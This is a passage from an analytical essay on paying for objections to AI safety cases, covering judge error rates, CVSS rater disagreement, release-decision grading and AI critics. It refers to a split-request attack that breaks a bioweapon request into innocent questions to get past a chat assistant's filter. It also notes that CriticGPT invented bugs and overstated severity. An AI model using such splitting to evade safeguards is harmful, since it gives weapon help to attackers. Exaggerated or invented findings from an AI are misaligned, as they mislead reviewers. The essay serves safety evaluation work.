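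Language models will supply free objections to any safety case a developer publishes, and may also make some of them easier to prove. Stenberg noted that demonstrating a flaw used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". A model could write the thirty innocent questions of the split-request attack and send them to the chat assistant in minutes. But the developer could run the same model itself without waiting for volunteers. It would still need a biologist to judge whether the answers would help a beginner make a weapon, and the biologist would probably want to be paid for giving up two weeks of other work.

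## Can the seriousness of an objection be judged reliably?

Most of the remedies described so far depend on somebody being able to tell a minor objection from a deep one. Somebody has to make that distinction before a developer can pay more for deep objections, make challengers bundle minor ones, or add a bonus for deep objections to fixed pay. Even a developer that pays nothing has to choose which objections its staff read first, although a mistake there doesn't cost it a $64,000 fee. The less someone trusts the judges, the more reason they have to prefer fixed pay or no pay to steep prices.

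### What a few wrong promotions cost

In the earlier example, a deep objection had to earn 128 times as much as a minor one. Suppose the judges recognise every deep objection but wrongly promote 10 per cent of the minor ones. On average, a minor objection then earns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 128 = 13.7

times its proper price. The table gives the same multiple for other prices and error rates.

| Deep fee ÷ minor fee | 1% promoted | 5% promoted | 10% promoted |
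| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 (Code4rena's ratio of high to medium) | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| 128 | 2.27 | 7.35 | 13.70 |

Mistaking 10 per cent of minor objections for serious ones would hardly matter at Code4rena's payout ratio. If a serious objection paid 128 times as much as a minor one, the same error rate would raise the pay for minor objections from $200 an hour to $2,740, while a deep search would still pay $200.

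Raising the deep fee further wouldn't help, because it also raises the payment for a minor objection wrongly graded as deep. In the example, a challenger spends 2.5 hours for each accepted minor objection and 320 hours for each accepted deep one, so 128 minor objections take as long as one deep one. If judges wrongly promote more than one minor objection in 128, or about 0.8 per cent, minor work pays better than deep work however high the deep fee is, even if the developer pays nothing for minor objections graded correctly. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a high enough fee can still make deep work pay as well as minor work, but that fee is about $177,000 instead of $64,000.

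Challengers can also raise the error rate by exaggerating. Suppose a plain description of the twelve repeated requests has a 1 per cent chance of promotion, and the title "headline safety figure is false" raises that to 10 per cent. The title would add about $5,700 to the expected fee and take a minute to write. Code4rena could refuse to pay for "clearly overinflated severity", but such a rule works only when the judge notices the exaggeration.

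The rarity of deep objections makes this worse. If challengers file sixty minor objections and one deep one, a 10 per cent error rate puts six minor objections in the top grade alongside the deep one, and the developer pays $384,000 for those six. Serious flaws are more common in code audits. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) counted 23,818 audit findings, of which 17.2 per cent were critical or high and 60.4 per cent low or informational. At the same error rate, about six of these lesser findings would be wrongly graded high for every seventeen that deserved a high grade.

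### How well raters of software flaws agree

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to score software vulnerabilities. A rater answers eight questions, such as whether the attack requires action by someone other than the attacker, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or more is critical, 7 to 8.9 is high, 4 to 6.9 is medium and 0.1 to 3.9 is low.

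In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four vulnerabilities each. One vulnerability let an attacker plant code in a web page that would run whenever someone visited the page. The official guidance counts the visit as an action by the victim, but only 58 per cent of raters did. Raters also disagreed about whether a flaw could harm anything beyond the vulnerable component. One participant compared asking ten people this question to tossing ten coins, and raters split roughly 60 to 40 on it for all five vulnerabilities the team checked.

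Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68 per cent of them changed at least one severity level. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so people hadn't simply become stricter.

The study also included two flaws that resemble minor objections: a web server that reveals its version number, and a missing protection that would make another attack harder. Neither does any damage by itself, so both should score zero under the CVSS specification. Only 9 per cent of raters gave the server a zero, and only 7 per cent gave the missing protection a zero. Most rated the server medium. One participant deliberately answered, incorrectly, that the attacker would need physical access, to lower the score to a level that seemed right.

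These results probably overstate the usual disagreement, because Wunder's team chose questions and vulnerabilities that experts had said cause arguments. But in a 2015 survey they cite, by Holm and Afridi, 38 per cent of ratings fell in a different severity level from the official one. That survey used mostly random vulnerabilities and an older version of CVSS. Wunder's team also found that years of using CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30 per cent of participants had never read it.

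Official scores conflict too. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) studied 44,180 vulnerabilities scored by both the US National Vulnerability Database and another organisation, such as the software's maker. In their main analysis, about 61 per cent had conflicting scores.

Some of these conflicts had good explanations. A flaw is less dangerous in a version of the software that has an extra protection on by default, just as the split-request objection is less serious if the model is too weak at biology to help anyone. In other cases, the software's maker knew things that the NVD didn't. Fuller descriptions may reduce these conflicts. Before 2025, 48 per cent of organisations typically differed from the NVD on at least one of the eight answers, and this later fell to 16 per cent as descriptions got longer. But the figure counts a vulnerability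 with only one score as an agreement, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

Audit contests provide less evidence, because the platforms don't appear to publish how often people dispute severity ratings or win those disputes. Audit firms do differ on what counts as a finding. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) compared one firm's audits with those of two others, and excluded 66 findings from ChainSecurity and 168 from ConsenSys Diligence as trivial. The first firm would have put such points in an appendix on code quality instead of listing them as findings.

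Judges of a safety case might be more reliable than CVSS raters, who typically spend five minutes on a flaw. With $64,000 at stake, a judge could spend days. But most CVSS questions are about fairly concrete facts, whereas a judge of an undercutting objection has to decide how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim.

### How well reviewers of arguments agree

No study seems to have measured how often two reviewers of the same safety case agree. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) calls writing such a case a subjective task, and notes that reviewers may have to extract the argument from the documents before they can assess it.

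The nearest evidence from safety and security work is a set of interviews about software certification in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). People who worked with Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, reported visible differences between American and European practice. People who worked with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, were much more positive about agreement between evaluators. The interviews didn't measure agreement, but they suggest that a mature field can achieve a decent amount of it. The paper also conjectures that evaluators would be more consistent if they could examine the code as well as documents about it. A developer could similarly give its judges the 1,000 test requests and the monitor's logs as well as the scores.

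Evidence from scientific peer review is less encouraging. The journal *PLOS ONE* tells reviewers to judge a paper's accuracy and ignore its importance. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) found that the journal's reviewers still agreed poorly, and that agreement hardly improved in the second or third round. But they were judging whole papers, which is a broader task than deciding whether one objection defeats one claim.

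### A test based on the release decision

Judges may agree more about severity if they all estimate the same definite quantity. In a four-week contest on eleven programs that run the Ethereum network, the organisers tied severity to the share of the network a flaw could affect. According to *SPECA* (2026), a critical flaw had to affect more than 50 per cent, a high one 33 per cent, a medium one 5 per cent and a low one 0.01 per cent. Judges could still disagree about how large that share was.

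A judge could rate the severity of an objection to a safety case by whether it would change the release decision, in line with Bloomfield and Rushby's condition that no credible remaining doubt would change the conclusion. The judge would assume the objection is right, work out which claims lose their support, and then decide whether the release should still go ahead on the same terms.

| If the objection is right | Twelve repeated requests | Split requests |
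| --- | --- | --- |
| Subclaim A (the filter) | Stands, with 978 of 988 blocked | Loses its support for attackers who split requests |
| Subclaim B (closing accounts) | Unaffected | Loses its support, because the monitor sees no blocked requests |
| Top claim | Stands | Loses its support |
| Release | Goes ahead with a corrected figure | Waits for new safeguards and tests |
| Grade | Minor | Deep |

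Assuming first that the objection is right separates disputes about its truth from disputes about its severity. Someone who thinks the thirty answers wouldn't help a beginner is disputing the truth of the split-request objection, and a biologist can help settle that. The test also removes most of the benefit of an alarming title, because "headline safety figure is false" leads to the same answers as a plain description of the repeats.

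Other objections are harder to grade. Suppose a challenger shows that all 1,000 requests came from forty templates. One judge might think that subclaim A still has enough support for a release with closer monitoring. Another might say that an unfamiliar kind of request could get past the filter without alerting the monitor, so subclaim B would be in doubt too. The judges agree about which evidence has weakened but disagree about how much evidence a release needs.

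The developer could also abuse the test by claiming it would have released the model anyway, which would make every objection count as minor. To prevent this, it should write down its conditions for release before challengers start. In the example, it might promise not to release the model if an untrained person can collect usable instructions before losing their account. The judge could then compare each objection with that promise and ignore what the developer says it would have done.

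Because small doubts can add up, the judge should also apply the test to all the open objections at once.

Nobody appears to have measured whether this test makes judges more consistent. A developer could find out fairly easily by having two people independently grade fifty old objections before it sets any prices. Agreement wouldn't prove that they were right, but frequent disagreement would be a good reason to avoid paying much more for deep objections than for minor ones. If judges grade one minor objection in ten as deep, a deep fee of eleven times the minor fee doubles what a minor objection earns on average.

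### Writing the rules down in advance

A developer could go further and write a formal rule for how much each defeater lowers confidence. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) proposes a small programming language for this. Users describe their confidence in words such as "low" or "high" instead of exact numbers. "High", for instance, might fully cover values from 0.6 to 0.8, and partly cover values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. For each claim, the user writes a rule that calculates confidence from the evidence, subclaims and defeaters directly beneath it. A defeater's label describes how credible it is, and a more credible defeater lowers confidence more.

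In the invented case, the top claim might take the lower of its two subclaims' confidence levels. The simplest rule for a defeater is to reverse its label. If a judge has high confidence in the split-request objection, both subclaims drop to low confidence, and so does the top claim.

The same rule gives an absurd result for the twelve repeats. Everyone is certain that the test contains them, so reversing "certain" leaves no confidence in subclaim A, even though the filter's score fell by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The user could write a different rule that limits the effect of the repeats, or reword the defeater as "unless the repeats make the score misleading", which hardly anyone would believe. Either way, the user has to judge how serious the repeats are before Certus can calculate anything.

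Certus does make that judgement visible. If the developer writes the rules before challengers file, it can't later play down the split-request objection without changing a rule that others can read. Diemert and Weber's example also includes a rule that refuting a defeater can't raise confidence in a claim above "high", however unlikely the defeater turns out to be. With rules like this, a developer couldn't become nearly certain of a claim just by answering trivial objections to it.

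A user can assign a confidence level directly to a claim, and Certus then ignores everything beneath it, including the defeaters. Diemert and Weber discourage this. They have tried Certus on part of a safety case for a car's adaptive cruise control, and say it still needs studies of whether practitioners can use it and trust the results.

### Who should judge

A developer that grades objections to its own safety case can save money and avoid delay by understating their seriousness, and challengers who graded their own objections would gain by exaggerating it.

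Software severity scores don't clearly show that vendors play down flaws or that bounty hunters exaggerate them. When vendors disagree with the NVD, they score flaws slightly lower than it does, once the baseline from Zhang and colleagues' regression is included. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vendors score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD, but that figure compares vendors with other kinds of organisation. They also suggest that bounty hunters may exaggerate the impact of flaws to qualify for rewards. Bounty platforms seem to disagree with the NVD more often about some kinds of impact, but their overall scores weren't significantly higher. Even if vendors score fairly, an AI developer might not, because it has more to gain from a low grade than a vendor that can issue a patch.

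Contest platforms usually have a third party decide how serious a flaw is. According to Zellic's *Code4rena free contests*, Code4rena's judges were independent auditors who earned a separate fee. Anyone who had competed in an audit could judge it only by giving up their awards, and Code4rena banned participants from lobbying judges privately. For contests from January 2026, Code4rena's *Post-judging QA (PJQA)* gave the client and participants with verified identities 48 hours to question the preliminary rulings. Sherlock's *Judging* describes a process in which other people's assessments reduced a lead judge's work and the result could become final without input from the client. Sherlock has since labelled its audit contests deprecated.

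An organiser can be biased too, because a platform that advertises serious findings has a reason to grade generously. Zellic's *Audit competition FAQ* criticises a sales presentation that claimed 248 high-severity issues in a contest with a $60,000 pot. For a contest of that size, this would be about one for every 12 lines of code. Zellic suspected that the number included duplicates, although it was criticising its competitors.

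Standing rulings can leave judges less room for bias. Under Code4rena's *Severity categorization*, a bug that affects only how a website displays information could not be rated above low. A developer and its judges could agree on similar rulings for repeated test items and mislabelled charts. This would settle many minor objections quickly, but deep objections are less likely to fit an existing ruling.

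For a safety case, the best arrangement is probably a judge whom both the developer and the challengers accept, and who earns the same fee whatever the ruling. The developer should supply facts, such as the result of an unpublished test, but should not grade how serious an objection is.

Objections that might earn the top fee could go to several judges. If each judge wrongly rates 10 per cent of minor objections as deep and their errors are independent, two judges will both be wrong about 1 per cent of minor objections, which is still more than one in 128, and three will all be wrong about 0.1 per cent. But if each recognises 80 per cent of deep objections, all three will recognise only 51 per cent. Their errors probably won't be independent, because they will all have read the same persuasive report.

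### Nitpicks from an AI critic

A developer might hope that software could find and grade objections more consistently than people. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied part of this problem in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using models that are now long out of date. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written.

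Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded them. Raters then compared four critiques at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that a critique had caught the known bug and whether it had missed anything clearly severe. They also rated whether it contained any nitpicks and whether it contained any invented problems.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. But it also raised far more nitpicks and reported more bugs that did not exist. People who edited its comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, and their reviews contained fewer nitpicks and nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's.

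McAleese's team could adjust this balance. They generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + *m* × number of passages criticised

The second term works like a fee per objection. A higher *m* produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. The team didn't know which setting would be most useful to people relying on the critiques. A developer setting the fee for minor objections has the same problem, because if it pays nothing for them, it may miss some serious ones.

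Raters agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. This is encouraging for seeded flaws, where the judge knows in advance what to look for, but it is a problem for any scheme that depends on sorting out minor objections. McAleese and colleagues also noticed that CriticGPT sometimes overstated the severity of the problems it found.

### Later AI systems

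By late 2026, an AI system could file mostly valid findings in a real contest. *Shuttle* (2026) describes one that competed against hundreds of researchers for a $50,000 pot. The system submitted 84 findings, of which the organisers accepted 78. It found six of the eight high-severity flaws and came third overall. Its findings were checked for scope, duplicates and a working demonstration before submission, so the result is little guide to how many bad ones it produced at first. Of its 74 distinct valid findings, 34 were of high or medium severity, and the other 40 were apparently minor.

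Judging how serious a flaw is looks harder than finding it, at least for small models. In *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits*, Putra, Saputra and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort audit findings into low, medium and high severity. The best accuracy was about 65 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for always answering "medium". The models tended to choose "medium" too often, so a scheme that paid according to their grades would underpay serious objections and overpay minor ones. These were small or older open models, and the most capable current models may do considerably better.

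A test can sometimes correct a grader's judgment. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), an AI auditor rates each bug on a four-level scale and predicts whether a user could trigger it. The system then tries to trigger the bug in the running program. A developer could check a demonstrated split-request attack in much the same way, but couldn't use this kind of test on an objection that consists only of reasoning.

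It may be safer to use AI only to reject objections on narrow grounds. The reviewer in *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026) can dismiss a finding only if the code is never used, the attack depends on a trusted source, or the problem is out of scope. *Beyond Code Reasoning* dropped two broader grounds because they removed true findings and barely reduced the false ones. For a safety case, the equivalent grounds might be that no claim relies on the evidence, that the attack needs the help of trusted staff, or that the case excludes the risk. The split-request objection would pass all these checks, but so would the twelve repeats, and a person would still have to grade them.
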